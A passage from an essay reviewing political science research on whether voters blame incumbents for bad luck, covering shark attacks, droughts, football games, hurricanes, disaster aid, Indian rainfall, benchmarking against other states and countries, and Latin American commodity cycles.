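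*Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), an article in *American Politics Research*, returns to the 1916 election and the damage the shark attacks did to tourism. If voters were reacting to lost income, the vote should have shifted most where the most people made a living from hotels and boarding houses, even in towns away from the beach. If fear of sharks was enough to change votes, tourist income should make little difference. Comparing beach towns with mainland towns is less informative because it can't separate these explanations and misses any mainland residents who worked at the resorts.

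Voters on the shore may well have punished Wilson for the shark attacks, but the evidence fits a 3-point loss only slightly better than it fits no effect. Gelman made a similar assessment in 2016 in Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*. The article adds that many of Achen and Bartels's other claims about voters do not depend on the shark finding, including their view that most people vote according to party loyalty and social identity.

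### The influenza that cost nobody an election

The influenza epidemic that swept the United States in the fall of 1918 killed more than half a million Americans, many of them in the weeks before that November's congressional elections. Achen and Bartels looked for signs that voters had punished the people in charge and found none. They also found none after plagues of locusts.

It seems strange that voters would punish a president for four deaths from shark attacks but nobody for an influenza epidemic. Achen and Bartels argue that people who are suffering turn against the government only after politicians or other groups persuade them that it is responsible, which happened on the Jersey Shore but not with influenza.

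Achen and Bartels criticized voters for punishing a president over sharks and droughts. They also criticized voters for not punishing anyone over influenza and locusts, writing that a rational electorate "could reasonably have held its leaders accountable". Fowler and Hall objected that if both punishing and not punishing count as failures, no election result could count in the voters' favor.

The two criticisms can be consistent, because voters who follow whoever assigns blame most loudly might punish an innocent government in one year and spare a negligent one in another. But Achen and Bartels support this theory of persuasion with a handful of cases whose election results they already knew. A proper test would first record how much newspapers and opposition politicians blamed the government for each of many disasters, and only then look at the votes.

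The role of blame also changes what "blind" voting means. If hardship moves votes only after someone has assigned blame for it, an incumbent's fate depends partly on the opposition's skill, not just on the size of the misfortune. An AI incident that harms few people could then lose an official more votes than one that harms many, if it comes with a simple story about who let it happen.

### Droughts and wet spells

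Droughts are a much better test than shark attacks because there are so many of them. Achen and Bartels studied the 48 contiguous states in the 27 presidential elections from 1896 to 2000, which gives nearly 1,300 state results. For each result, they used an index of how unusually dry or wet the state had been, and they counted both extremes as hardship because both can ruin crops. Presidents can't control the weather, and it doesn't depend on whether a state is loyal to the president's party.

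The president's party lost votes when the weather was bad. It typically lost 0.7 points of the vote in a state, and about 1.5 points in extreme years. Achen and Bartels write that voters "punish most of the time", but there are quite a few exceptions. In some elections the estimated loss was many times the average, and in others there was no loss or the party gained votes.

The best-known figure from this work is for the 2000 election, one of those with a large estimate. Achen and Bartels calculated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore, the candidate of the president's party, because their states had been too dry or too wet. That is between 2 and 3 percent of the votes cast that year. The estimate is based on a single election in 48 states, so it deserves much less confidence than the average over the whole century.

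Some of the variation is expected, because a drought matters more where many people farm, and the share of Americans who farm fell sharply over the period. The government also did far more for farmers in some decades than in others. But variation also makes the result harder to disprove. If voters in one election seem to reward the president for a drought, a believer can say the drought did little economic damage, and a skeptic can say the whole pattern is noise.

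As Achen and Bartels pointed out, Fowler and Hall did not re-analyze the droughts, but their objection about coastal counties applies there too. A drought usually crosses state lines, and in a bad year it may cover most of the Great Plains, where the states also share an economy and often swing the same way in elections for reasons unrelated to rain. The nearly 1,300 state results may therefore contain only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

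A placebo test could settle how serious this is. A researcher could match the weather map from one election year with the votes from another, such as the rainfall of 1936 with the election of 1972. Neighboring places would still be next to each other on the map, but the weather could no longer have caused the vote. If the mismatched maps often produced a loss of 0.7 points, the original finding would be in doubt. If they almost never did, it would be much stronger than the shark result.

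*Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, reviews research that also points toward an effect, mostly from outside the United States. In Indian elections, governing coalitions lost 3.25 points when rainfall was one standard deviation away from the ideal amount. That is more than four times the typical American figure, which makes sense because far more Indian voters depend on the harvest. A study of 156 countries over 35 years found that floods, windstorms and other natural disasters made governments more likely to lose power. In the United States, voters punished the president's party for tornado damage.

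These studies have different authors, use different methods and examine different kinds of weather, so an error in one would not invalidate the others. Researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, it is reasonable to believe that bad weather reduces incumbents' share of the vote, and that the effect in American presidential elections is usually small.

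The drought data show that voters respond to hardship, but they don't by themselves show that this response is *blind* retrospection. Although officials don't cause droughts, they decide how much help to send, and a voter might have good reason to judge them on that.

### College football

Healy, Malhotra and Mo studied college football because nobody expects the government to do anything about a lost game. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (2010), they compared game results with the votes in each team's home county. A win in the ten days before the election gave the incumbent party about 1.6 extra percentage points of the vote in races for president, senator and governor. The effect was larger for teams with more devoted fans.

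Strong teams win more often, and their home counties might differ politically from others, so the researchers used betting odds to isolate the surprising part of each result. They also ran a placebo test with games played after the election, which could not have influenced the vote. In a survey during the 2009 college basketball tournament, they found that surprising wins raised approval of the president, but the effect shrank when they drew people's attention to the game. This suggests that fans in a good mood felt better about everything, including the government, without noticing why, a mechanism quite different from the one on the Jersey Shore.

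In *College football, elections, and false-positive results in observational research* (2015), Fowler and Pablo Montagnes reexamined the data. They thought the research design was credible but concluded that the finding was probably a false positive that arose by chance. They reached this view by asking what else should be true if football really affected votes.

If a good mood makes voters kinder to incumbents, it should help both a Democratic governor and a Republican president seeking re-election on the same day. Fowler and Montagnes looked at counties where incumbents from different parties were on the ballot together and could not find this effect. This comparison is useful because anything that simply pushed a county toward one party would help one incumbent and hurt the other.

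The other checks also cast doubt on the supposed effect. It was stronger in counties where people cared less about college football, and just as strong in parts of the state far from the team's home. It was no weaker when the incumbent was not running. Professional football, which has a bigger audience, had no effect. Any one of these results could be an accident, but together they make the original finding look much more like noise than an effect of fans' moods.

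Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied in the same year that a judgment about false positives should rest on all the evidence, including their survey. Achen and Bartels side with them, citing research that links the records of professional sports teams to the re-election of mayors, and a study by Ethan Busby, James Druckman and Alexandria Fredendall. The three surveyed students at the two universities that played in the national championship game of January 2015, and found that the result affected opinions of President Obama. Polls of this kind show that a game can change what people tell a pollster a few days later, which is easier to believe than a change in votes and matters less.

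Gelman found the football study reasonable in 2012, but wrote four years later in *Do shark attacks influence elections?* that experience with selective reporting had changed that view. Researchers can look at football, basketball, the weather, television and hundreds of other things that might affect a voter's mood. If they publish only statistically significant results, the journals will fill up with effects that don't exist.

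*The piranha problem* (2021), by Gelman and several co-authors, adds a mathematical reason for doubt. A large number of big, independent effects can't all act on the same outcome, because together they would produce more variation than the outcome has. Suppose a county's vote typically strays about 4 points from what the economy and party loyalty would predict, which is a variance of 16. If the home team is equally likely to win or lose a game, and the vote differs by 1.6 points between a win and a loss, the game contributes a variance of about 0.64. Twenty-five independent influences of that size would account for all the unexplained variation and leave nothing for the candidates, the campaign or local issues. Football could be one of the few influences this large, but there is no obvious reason why it should be.

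The debate continued in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022. Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber joined Malhotra and Mo to replicate the research under open-science rules, which are meant to stop researchers from adjusting an analysis after seeing the results. Fowler and Montagnes responded with *Distinguishing between false positives and genuine results*, and the two teams disagreed about how to replicate a study that relies on past elections. Researchers can't rerun those elections, and each new one adds only a weekend or two of games.

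Researchers can get new data sooner by looking at other countries. In *Evidence for the Irrelevance of Irrelevant Events* (2021), Stefan Müller and Liam Kneafsey studied Ireland, where Gaelic football and hurling teams represent whole counties and have passionate fans. If sport affected votes anywhere, it should have done so there, but Müller and Kneafsey found no evidence of an effect.

A big game can probably lift people's opinion of a president for a short time, but nobody has shown convincingly that it changes election results. The 1.6-point claim is therefore too weak to use in arguments about how well voters do their job.

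### How often bad luck could remove someone

Even a real effect may rarely change who wins an election. A loss of 0.7 points changes the winner only if the incumbent would otherwise have received between 50 and 50.7 percent of the vote. Suppose incumbents' shares across many states follow a bell curve centered on 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. About 3.5 percent would fall in that range, so a typical drought would change roughly one result in 30. A loss of 1.5 points would change about one in 13.

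Football could affect elections far less, even if the original estimate were right. A team's home county might contain 5 percent of a state's voters, so a gain of 1.6 points there would add 0.08 points statewide. Wilson lost New Jersey, where the shark attacks happened, by more than ten points in 1916 but still won the presidency.

Effects this small don't make elections random, and officials keep most of their incentive to do well. But the weather is only one source of luck, and a fairly mild one for most modern voters. A recession that begins abroad can reduce incomes much more than a dry summer, and so could job losses from AI if they came quickly. Droughts are a better guide to such cases than shark attacks or football games, because they cost many people money and recur often enough to study.

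Even when voters' response to hardship is well measured, people can disagree about whether it was irrational. In comments that Gelman published, Fowler complained that irrationality is too loose a theory to test, since it could show up on one beach, along the whole coast or across the state. Fowler proposed that the two camps agree in advance on tests both would accept, then collect the data together. Droughts would suit such a project well because the pattern of dry and wet states changes from one presidential election to the next. Before the 2028 election, both sides could agree on a drought index and a comparison, and state the size of effect they expect.

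## When punishing officials for disasters makes sense

The damage a hurricane does depends partly on officials, who decide how much to spend on levees and who runs the emergency services. A storm can therefore give voters evidence about a government that they would never get in calm weather, even if they don't blame it for the storm itself. Ashworth and colleagues built their 2018 argument on this point. They accept that incumbents lose elections because of disasters, but deny that this alone proves voters irrational.

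### What voters can learn from a hurricane

Suppose some officials are good and others bad. Voters want a good one for the next term but can't tell which is which. Good officials cope well with a disaster 80 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent of the time. The challenger has a 50 percent chance of being good.

If voters give an incumbent a 60 percent chance of being good and a challenger a 50 percent chance, they always keep the incumbent in calm times, when they learn nothing new. Suppose a hurricane strikes 100 such incumbents, and 48 of the 60 good ones and 16 of the 40 bad ones cope well. Of the 64 who cope well, 75 percent are good, so voters keep them. Of the 36 who cope badly, only a third are good, which is worse than the challenger's 50 percent, so voters remove them. The hurricane has raised the incumbent's chance of defeat from zero to 36 percent.

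A hurricane can help an incumbent who is behind the challenger. If voters think there is only a 40 percent chance that the incumbent is good, the incumbent always loses when there is no hurricane but wins reelection 56 percent of the time after one.

| Incumbent's chance of being good | Result in calm times | Chance of coping well | Chance of being good after coping well | Chance of being good after coping badly | Chance of re-election after a disaster |
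|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always wins | 64% | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| 40% | Always loses | 56% | 57% | 18% | 56% |

Voters choose better when they have seen how an official copes with a hurricane. With the stronger incumbent, the chance that a good official holds office next term rises from 60 percent in calm times to 66 percent after a hurricane. With the weaker one, it rises from 50 to 54 percent. Voters still treat some officials unjustly, since a third of the stronger incumbents they remove are good officials who happened to cope badly.

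### Why gains and losses need not cancel out

Achen and Bartels started from a different premise. They wrote in a 2004 paper, quoted by Ashworth and colleagues, that voters who assign responsibility sensibly should be "entirely unresponsive to natural disasters, at least on average". Some officials would cope well and gain votes, others would cope badly and lose them, so rational voters would reward officials about as often as they punished them.

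This is true of voters' opinions. In the example, 64 of the stronger incumbents rise to 75 percent in voters' estimation and 36 fall to 33 percent, so the average is still 60 percent. But an election is a yes-or-no decision, so an incumbent who was already going to win gets no electoral benefit from a better reputation and can be voted out because of a worse one.

The average effect on re-election therefore depends on how many incumbents were ahead before the disaster. If 80 percent of incumbents resemble the stronger one in the example and 20 percent the weaker one, a disaster lowers the share who win from 80 to 62 percent. If the two types are equally common, it raises the share from 50 to 60 percent. Incumbents are probably ahead more often than not, because voters preferred them last time, so a rational electorate could easily remove more officials after disasters than in calm times.

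However, the drought studies mostly measure vote shares, for which the argument is weaker. If an incumbent's vote share rose and fell in proportion to voters' opinion, the gains and losses would cancel out, just as the changes in opinion do. Learning of this kind can explain an average loss of votes only if bad news drives away more voters than good news attracts. That could happen where most voters already support the incumbent and few are left to win over.

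Lost votes have another rational explanation. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012) point out in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* that voters may know the weather was bad without knowing how much of their lost income it explains. In their simplest model, income is the sum of the politician's ability, the weather and luck, each spread evenly over a range one unit wide. When voters can measure the weather's effect, they subtract it, and a drought leaves their opinion of the politician unchanged. When they can't see the effect at all, they credit or blame the politician for a third of any change in income. A drought that cuts incomes by 0.3 then lowers their estimate of the politician's ability by 0.1, which is the best guess they can make even though the politician didn't cause the drought.

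### Disasters that reveal ability and disasters that hide it

The full model of Ashworth and colleagues has an incumbent, a challenger and one voter. Each politician is good or bad, and the voter knows only the probability that each is good. During the first term the voter observes how severe the disaster was and how well things turned out, which also depends on luck the voter can't see. The voter then picks the politician more likely to be good. Officials in the model can't work harder or send relief. Ashworth and colleagues leave these choices out for simplicity and argue that including them would not change the voter's logic, because on election day a rational voter cares only about future performance.

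A disaster's effect on an incumbent's chances depends largely on how it changes the gap between the results of good and bad officials. If the gap stays the same, the voter's lower standard exactly offsets the damage, as described earlier, and the incumbent's chances don't change. Earlier researchers had treated this special case as the general one. If the gap widens, the disaster "amplifies" the effect of ability, as a hurricane does when one governor has maintained the levees and another has not. If the gap narrows, the disaster "mutes" the effect of ability. For example, a good governor may normally attract more investment than a bad one, but the two look the same after a disaster severe enough to stop all investment.

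When luck follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, the voter keeps the incumbent if the result is at least

(G + B)/2 + L/(G − B)

Here G and B are the average results under a good and a bad official, and L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the challenger's odds of being good to the incumbent's. If the challenger has a 50 percent chance of being good and the incumbent has a 60 percent chance, L is about −0.41.

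Suppose that in calm times a good official delivers 5 on average and a bad one 4.9. The formula gives a standard of 0.9, so low that the incumbent is practically certain to win. Now suppose a hurricane reduces the averages to 4 and 2. The standard rises to 2.8, and the incumbent's chance of re-election falls to 62 percent. The voter is right to demand more after the hurricane, even though it lowers the results of good and bad officials alike, because a result of 2.5 is now much more likely under a bad official than under a good one.

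The model predicts that a disaster that reveals ability hurts an incumbent who is ahead if the challenger has no better than an even chance of being good. It helps an incumbent who is behind if the challenger has at least an even chance. These predictions reverse when the disaster hides ability. In other cases, such as when the incumbent has an 80 percent chance of being good and the challenger has a 70 percent chance, the result depends on the details.

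The same reasoning applies to an AI incident that a regulator could not have stopped. Suppose criminals use an AI system developed abroad to shut down hospital computers across a state. The regulator had no power over the developer, but the public can see whether the regulator knew which hospitals were exposed, had arranged backups and could order the affected software disconnected. Voters who judge the governor on that response have good evidence of how the state would handle the next incident. If the attack was so severe that no plan would have helped, rational voters would barely change their opinion of the governor, because they have learned very little.

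To show that voters are irrational, a researcher therefore needs to know not only whether disasters reduce the incumbent's vote, but also how voters rated the candidates beforehand and whether the disaster revealed ability or hid it. The exception is an event with no bearing on the quality of government, which the model predicts will have no effect on votes. Ashworth and colleagues put college football in this category, which makes it a cleaner test than droughts, though the evidence that football changes votes is weak. Comparing popular and unpopular incumbents after the same storms would be a harder test of the theory. If disasters that reveal ability hurt both equally, voters would not be learning in the way the model describes.

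### Storm damage and federal aid in the United States

Voters can also judge what officials do after a disaster, and US law makes this unusually easy to study. Only a governor can ask for a federal disaster declaration, which makes federal aid possible, and only the president can grant or refuse it. In early 2008, for example, Governor Rod Blagojevich of Illinois requested a declaration for flooded Livingston County, and President George W. Bush refused. One resident whose house had filled with mud told a reporter she blamed the river but thought it was unfair to get no help.

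Gasper and Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), examined whether votes reflect this division of roles. They studied more than 3,100 counties in elections for governor from 1970 to 2006 and for president from 1972 to 2004. For each county they recorded storm damage, declarations and refusals in the six months before the election. They controlled for past votes, income and lasting differences between counties.

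| Event in the six months before the election | Change in governor's vote, in points | Change in vote for president's party, in points |
|---|---|---|
| President grants the governor's request | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| President refuses the governor's request | +2.7 | −0.9 |

The refusals are the most interesting result. When a president refuses a governor's request for disaster aid, the county receives nothing, yet the governor gains votes and the president loses them. If voters reacted only to their own losses, they would have no reason to treat the two officials differently. Gasper and Reeves caution that county results can't show how individual voters reasoned. Local newspapers and politicians may have caused much of this effect by publicizing who refused what.

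Incumbents also lost votes because of the damage, even after the researchers accounted for the response. Governors lost one point for about $1,950 of damage per 10,000 residents, and the president's party lost a quarter of a point for $20,000. The governors' figure is hard to take literally, since it amounts to 20 cents per person. It comes from a logarithmic scale on which the first few dollars count most, so it may reflect whether a storm happened more than how much it destroyed. In every case observed, governors gained more votes from a declaration than they lost from the damage.

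There are reasons to distrust the exact numbers, though the direction of the refusal result is more believable than its size. A refusal affects a whole state, yet the reported margins of error are about as small as they would be if every county were separate evidence, the same problem that undermined the shark study. In a supplementary analysis of governors elected in presidential years, declarations reduced the governor's vote. Reeves also found that presidents are more likely to help battleground states, so aid may come with extra campaigning. And Gasper and Reeves acknowledge that *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) found no reward for governors who obtained federal aid.

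If the results are right, governors gain from asking for aid whether or not the president agrees, so they have a reason to ask after every storm, even when aid isn't warranted. Healy and Malhotra found another distortion, in that voters reward the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness.

### Rainfall and relief in India

India offers a much larger test, with higher stakes for voters. Cole and colleagues studied 21,532 contests in state elections from 1977 to 1999, in which people cast 1.58 billion votes. Most voters depended on agriculture, and the monsoon varied a great deal from district to district. As mentioned earlier, they estimated that governing coalitions lost 3.25 points when rainfall was one standard deviation from ideal. Rainfall that far from ideal also reduced the value of crops by about 5 percent.

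They also ran the kind of placebo test that the American drought study needs, matching each year's rain with the previous election's results. They found no effect on those earlier votes, which makes it much harder to dismiss the main finding as a coincidence of geography.

Voters blamed the state government. Local incumbents from the ruling coalition lost about 2 points when the rain was one standard deviation from ideal, while incumbents from opposition parties gained about 2. This is reasonable, because state governments in India are responsible for disaster relief.

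States raised relief spending by about 19 percent for each standard deviation of bad rain. The researchers estimate that a coalition would lose about 4.25 points if it did not increase relief, and about 3.75 if it raised it by the average amount. The average increase thus won back roughly a seventh of the votes lost because of the weather. An increase twice as large would win back about a quarter.

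The learning account may not explain such a small reward. In the hurricane example, officials who cope well end up with better reputations, but in India even the most generous governments lost votes. Voters might still be rational if they couldn't tell how much of their loss was due to the rain, or if they knew that relief reached the wrong people. The data can't settle this, because they show relief spending only for whole states, not for the districts where voters lived. More competent governments may also spend more on relief and win votes for other reasons, although controlling for state growth, budget deficits and party made little difference to the result.

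The timing of voters' response is harder to defend. Governments lost votes over bad rain only if it fell in the year before the election. Rain and relief two years before the election had no detectable effect, and Cole and colleagues could rule out a loss of even one point. If relief is evidence of competence, voters should consider a government's performance in its third year as well as its fifth. They could rationally ignore the earlier evidence only if governments' ability changed very quickly. Indian governments may have noticed the pattern. Their relief spending seemed to respond more strongly to bad rain in election years, though this difference could be due to chance.

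Education did not obviously help, since the researchers found no significant difference between more and less literate districts in how strongly voters reacted to the rain.

### Mistakes that learning cannot explain

In a real election, a defender of rational voters can nearly always suggest some hidden information that makes the voters' choice sensible. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, ruled this out with three experiments in which participants played simple games and judged an incumbent's performance. They told participants to judge the incumbent's overall record and paid them according to how well they did so.

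Participants still made the mistakes that scholars suspect real voters make. They gave too much weight to recent results when the researchers pointed out that an election was coming soon after those results. They let the outcome of an unrelated lottery affect whether they kept the incumbent. Rhetoric that encouraged them to focus on recent performance also swayed them, although following it cost them money.

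The lottery result is the strongest evidence against the learning account. Voters can learn from a hurricane whether a governor prepared, but the incumbent had nothing to do with the lottery. Participants had to judge the incumbent from past results, and the lottery was not one of them, so a rational participant would have ignored it.

It is less clear how much this bias matters outside a game. Hart and Matthews argue that earlier experiments cut short the process by which people gather information over time and form an opinion of it. When they let that process run naturally in their own eleven experiments, they found little support for blind retrospection but a clear bias toward recent results. That recency bias has appeared in American presidential elections, Indian state elections and two separate sets of experiments. It is the best-supported of the failings that scholars attribute to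 voters, while the influence of unrelated luck is more doubtful.

Voters can also misjudge the response itself if they misremember what seemed wise at the time. Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight bias and trust in government*, asked Americans about Covid-19 restrictions at the onset of the first wave and again at its peak. By the peak, the average participant remembered supporting stricter measures at the onset than they actually had. The more people's memories had shifted, the more trust in the government they lost, and the experiment was designed to show that the false memory caused the loss. These participants were judging the response, as the learning account recommends, but they compared it with measures they had not supported at the time.

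### Why better voters may not get better government

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) show in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that government might not improve even if voters knew more and made fewer of these mistakes, because politicians change their behavior when voters do.

In one of their models, voters want a policy of 0 on a numerical scale. Moderate politicians always choose 0, but an extremist incumbent prefers 1 and an extremist challenger prefers −1. Voters lose the square of the distance between the policy and 0, so they lose 1 under a policy of 1 and 0.25 under a policy of 0.5. There are two terms, with an election between them.

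If voters see only how their own lives have gone, which depends on luck as well as policy, an extremist compromises, because each step toward 0 makes voters a little better off and re-election a little more likely. If voters can see the policy itself, partial compromise doesn't help, because any policy other than 0 reveals the official as an extremist. The extremist must then either choose 0, as a moderate would, or choose 1 and lose the election.

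Suppose half of all politicians are moderates and luck has a spread of 1. The table gives voters' average loss over both terms in this model, depending on how much everyone cares about the second term.

| Weight on the second term | Voters see only their own welfare | Voters see the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| One half | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When the second term counts for half, information helps voters. An extremist who would otherwise have chosen a policy of about 0.5 imitates a moderate and chooses 0. Voters then can't tell the two apart, so half of the incumbents they re-elect are extremists, but the better policy in the first term more than makes up for this. When the second term counts for only a quarter, information hurts voters, because an extremist who would have compromised at about 0.76 gives up on re-election and chooses 1. Voters can then more easily pick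 a moderate for the second term, but this doesn't make up for the worse policy in the first.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find that in the typical case voters are better off with at least a little irrationality, because a rational voter chooses with only the next term in mind and can't credibly threaten to do otherwise. They argue that evidence about voters alone can't show whether a democracy is working well, because it leaves out how politicians respond. They don't claim that real voters are better off ignorant or irrational.

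In the hurricane example, suppose voters think an incumbent has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the incumbent copes badly, that estimate falls to 75 percent, still well above the challenger's 50, so rational voters keep the incumbent. An official with that reputation can neglect the levees without risking defeat. Removing such incumbents after they cope badly would usually be a mistake on election day, since three out of four would be good. But if officials expected voters to remove everyone who coped badly, even the most popular would have a reason to prepare.

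## Judging officials by comparison with others

Voters who can't tell how much of a bad result was bad luck can still look at how other officials did in the same conditions. If a state loses 3 percent of its office jobs in a year when most states lose 5 percent, its governor has probably not done badly, whatever caused the losses. Political scientists call the comparable case a benchmark. The voter subtracts the average result of comparable places from the official's result and judges the official on the difference. This removes the effect of luck that affected all of the places equally.

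### How much comparison helps

The earlier model, in which a result is the sum of ability, effort and luck, can show how much comparison helps. Suppose ability has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 9. A voter who looks only at one governor's result keeps 60 percent of above-average incumbents. Now suppose that 8 of the 9 units of variance in luck come from things every state shares, such as a national recession. A voter who could remove all the shared luck would face a remaining luck variance of 1 and would keep 75 percent of above-average incumbents.

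Nobody can observe shared luck directly. Voters have to estimate it from other states' results, which also reflect the abilities of other governors and luck particular to those states. If the voter subtracts the average result of n other states, the noise that remains has a variance of

1 + 2/n

The 1 is the home state's own luck. Each other state adds 1 unit for its governor's ability and 1 for its luck, and averaging over n states divides that total by n.

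| Other states in the comparison | Variance of the remaining noise | Chance of keeping an above-average incumbent | Gain from a little more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 72% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 74% | 0.27 |
| 49 | 1.04 | 75% | 0.28 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few states. Comparison also gives governors a stronger reason to work, because their fate depends less on the national economy.

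A badly chosen benchmark makes the voter's judgment worse. Subtracting a single neighbor's result helps only if the two states share more than 5 of the 9 units of luck. If they share none, the subtraction adds the neighbor's luck to the home state's, and the voter keeps only 57 percent of above-average incumbents.

### Neighboring states' taxes

Besley and Case (1995), in *Incumbent behavior*, studied whether American voters compare their taxes with those in neighboring states. In their model, good officials charge exactly what public services cost, and bad ones add a fixed sum for themselves. Voters don't know the true cost, but if two neighboring states always face the same costs and one charges more, its official must be bad. If both charge the same, voters can't tell whether both officials are good or both are bad, so a bad official can go undetected only when the neighbor's official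 is bad too. If 60 percent of officials are good, comparison reduces the chance that voters re-elect a bad one by 60 percent.

In this model, comparison can also lead a bad official in a state with high costs to decide that looking respectable is no longer worth taking less, and to take as much as possible in the first term. Voters may then pay higher taxes for a while, though they also get rid of more bad officials.

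The data cover governors of the 48 contiguous states from 1960 on. In the 1992 working paper version, Besley and Case report that a tax increase made a governor more likely to lose office, but not if neighboring states raised their taxes at the same time. Governors seem to have expected this. When neighbors' taxes rose by a dollar, a state raised its own by about 10 to 15 cents, or more in some estimates. Term-limited governors raised taxes by about $7 a person.

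These results rest on two sets of elections, one of 85 and one of 266, and Besley and Case counted most governors who chose to retire as if they had been defeated. They also mention another explanation, credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Voters may have their own idea of a reasonable tax increase, and neighboring states' taxes may happen to follow it. In that case voters would still be filtering out shared luck, but without comparing their state with its neighbors.

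A state government is much easier to judge on its taxes than on the state's economy, because it sets taxes directly and anyone can read the rate.

### Governors and the price of oil

Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, found that voters judge their state's economy relative to the national one. In a newspaper article on the same research, *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, Leigh and Wolfers (2002) wrote that they had examined every election for governor since the Second World War and found no tendency for voters to punish governors for a national downturn. This supports the idea that voters filter out luck.

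But voters filter out economic luck only crudely. Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when the price of oil was rising and remove them when it fell. In manufacturing states that depend on oil, high oil prices led voters to remove their governors. States whose economies swing more than the nation's re-elected incumbents in national booms and threw them out in recessions.

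Simple subtraction produces this mistake. Suppose that both the nation and a state normally grow by 2 percent a year, but the state swings one and a half times as far above or below that rate. In a boom the nation grows by 4 percent and the state by 5. In a recession the nation shrinks by 2 percent and the state by 4. A voter who subtracts national growth will credit the governor with an extra point in the boom and blame the governor for two lost points in the recession, although the governor did nothing in either year. A better benchmark would be a group of states with similar industries.

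Leigh and Wolfers trace the mistake to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining events by the people involved and neglecting their circumstances. They add that corporate boards are also bad at paying chief executives for good management rather than good luck. So the directors of an AI company may not judge its head any more carefully than voters judge a governor.

Ebeid and Rodden, in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting* (2006), give voters more credit. They found that the economy was only weakly linked to governors' electoral success in states that depend on natural resources and farming, but strongly linked elsewhere, as we would expect if voters knew that world prices drive some state economies. Both studies may be right, since voters who only partly allow for world prices would still reward a governor a little for expensive oil.

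### Comparison across borders

Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, applied the same idea to countries. They split each country's growth into world growth and the gap between the country's growth and the world's. Votes for incumbents followed the gap more closely than the country's overall growth. They also found that news coverage of the economy already reflected such comparisons, so voters might benchmark without looking up other countries' figures.

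Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville (2021), in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, challenged this evidence. Much of the dispute concerns how to read an equation. The benchmarking model is

vote = a × (home growth − world growth) + b × world growth

which can be rearranged as

vote = a × home growth + (b − a) × world growth

So a is the effect of home growth when world growth stays the same. If voters ignore other countries and give the government one extra point of the vote for each point of home growth, the first equation will give a = 1 and b = 1. The gap between home and world growth will then appear to matter a great deal, even though no voter has compared anything. The test for comparison is whether b is smaller than a. If voters compared perfectly, b would be zero, because growth shared by every country would earn their government no extra votes.

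Arel-Bundock and colleagues found little evidence that voters discount world growth in this way. Kayser and Peress defended their finding with updated data in the same issue. The question is hard to settle because it depends on the difference between a and b, which researchers can estimate less precisely than the effect of home growth, and because rich countries' growth rates tend to move together. Voters react to their own economy, but it remains uncertain whether they also compare it with other countries' economies.

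### Latin American presidents and commodity prices

Latin America should be a good place to see how well voters discount luck, because its countries share so much of it. Talvi and Martinez (2025), in *Fifty years of economic and political cycles in Latin America*, attribute 75 percent of the fluctuations in the region's GDP to growth in the United States and China, commodity prices and conditions on international financial markets.

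Campello and Zucco report in *Presidential success and the world economy* (2016) that two outside forces, commodity prices and US interest rates, strongly affect presidents' popularity and re-election prospects in many Latin American countries. They combine the two into an index of "good economic times". In *Do Brazilian voters distinguish merit from luck* (Good Authority, 2014), Campello says that this index alone explains about 65 percent of the monthly variation in Brazilian presidents' popularity between 1987 and 2013. Adding growth, employment, inflation and the exchange rate explains little more.

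In February 2014, Campello and Zucco used the model to forecast that President Dilma Rousseff would have 40 to 45 percent approval by the first round of that year's election and would win a second term. Rousseff trailed in the polls at times during the campaign but won by about 3 points. One correct forecast is weak evidence for the model. The 65 percent figure is also weaker evidence than its sample of more than 300 months suggests, because commodity prices and popularity both change slowly and those years contain only a few booms and busts.

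The fortunes of individual presidents are hard to explain without luck, though. In *Representation in Volatile Economies*, the introduction to a book on the subject, Campello and Zucco describe Carlos Andrés Pérez, who governed Venezuela during the oil boom of the 1970s and left office popular. He won the presidency again a decade later by promising to bring back the good times, but oil was now cheap, and he was forced out early after mass protests and two coup attempts. In the 2000s, when Chinese demand pushed up commodity prices, the popularity of both Álvaro Uribe, on the right in Colombia, and Hugo Chávez, on the left in Venezuela, rose sharply. Voters who looked across the border would have seen a president with the opposite policies having the same success.

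Experts make this mistake too. *The Economist* announced in 2009 that Brazil was taking off and asked in 2013 whether Brazil had blown it. Both reports acknowledged the world economy but concentrated on Brazilian policy. Campello and Zucco admit that they too tend to see presidents who govern in good times as more competent. In their survey experiments, telling people about outside conditions changed the judgments of only politically sophisticated respondents, and only slightly. They therefore put more hope in shielding voters from economic swings, for example with budget rules that make governments save in good years and spend in bad ones.

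*The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success*, a published reply to their account, accepts that the global economy matters in the region but argues that its effect on presidents depends on how much control national policymakers have. If voters react more strongly to the economy where governments have more control over it, they are paying some attention to who is responsible after all.

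### Giving voters the information

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, tests whether voters judge officials better when they are given the facts. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they spent federal money, and passing the findings to the media. The paper compares mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with mayors whose audits found similar levels of corruption but came out afterward. Voters punished corrupt mayors when the findings came out before the election, and the effect was stronger in places with a local radio station.

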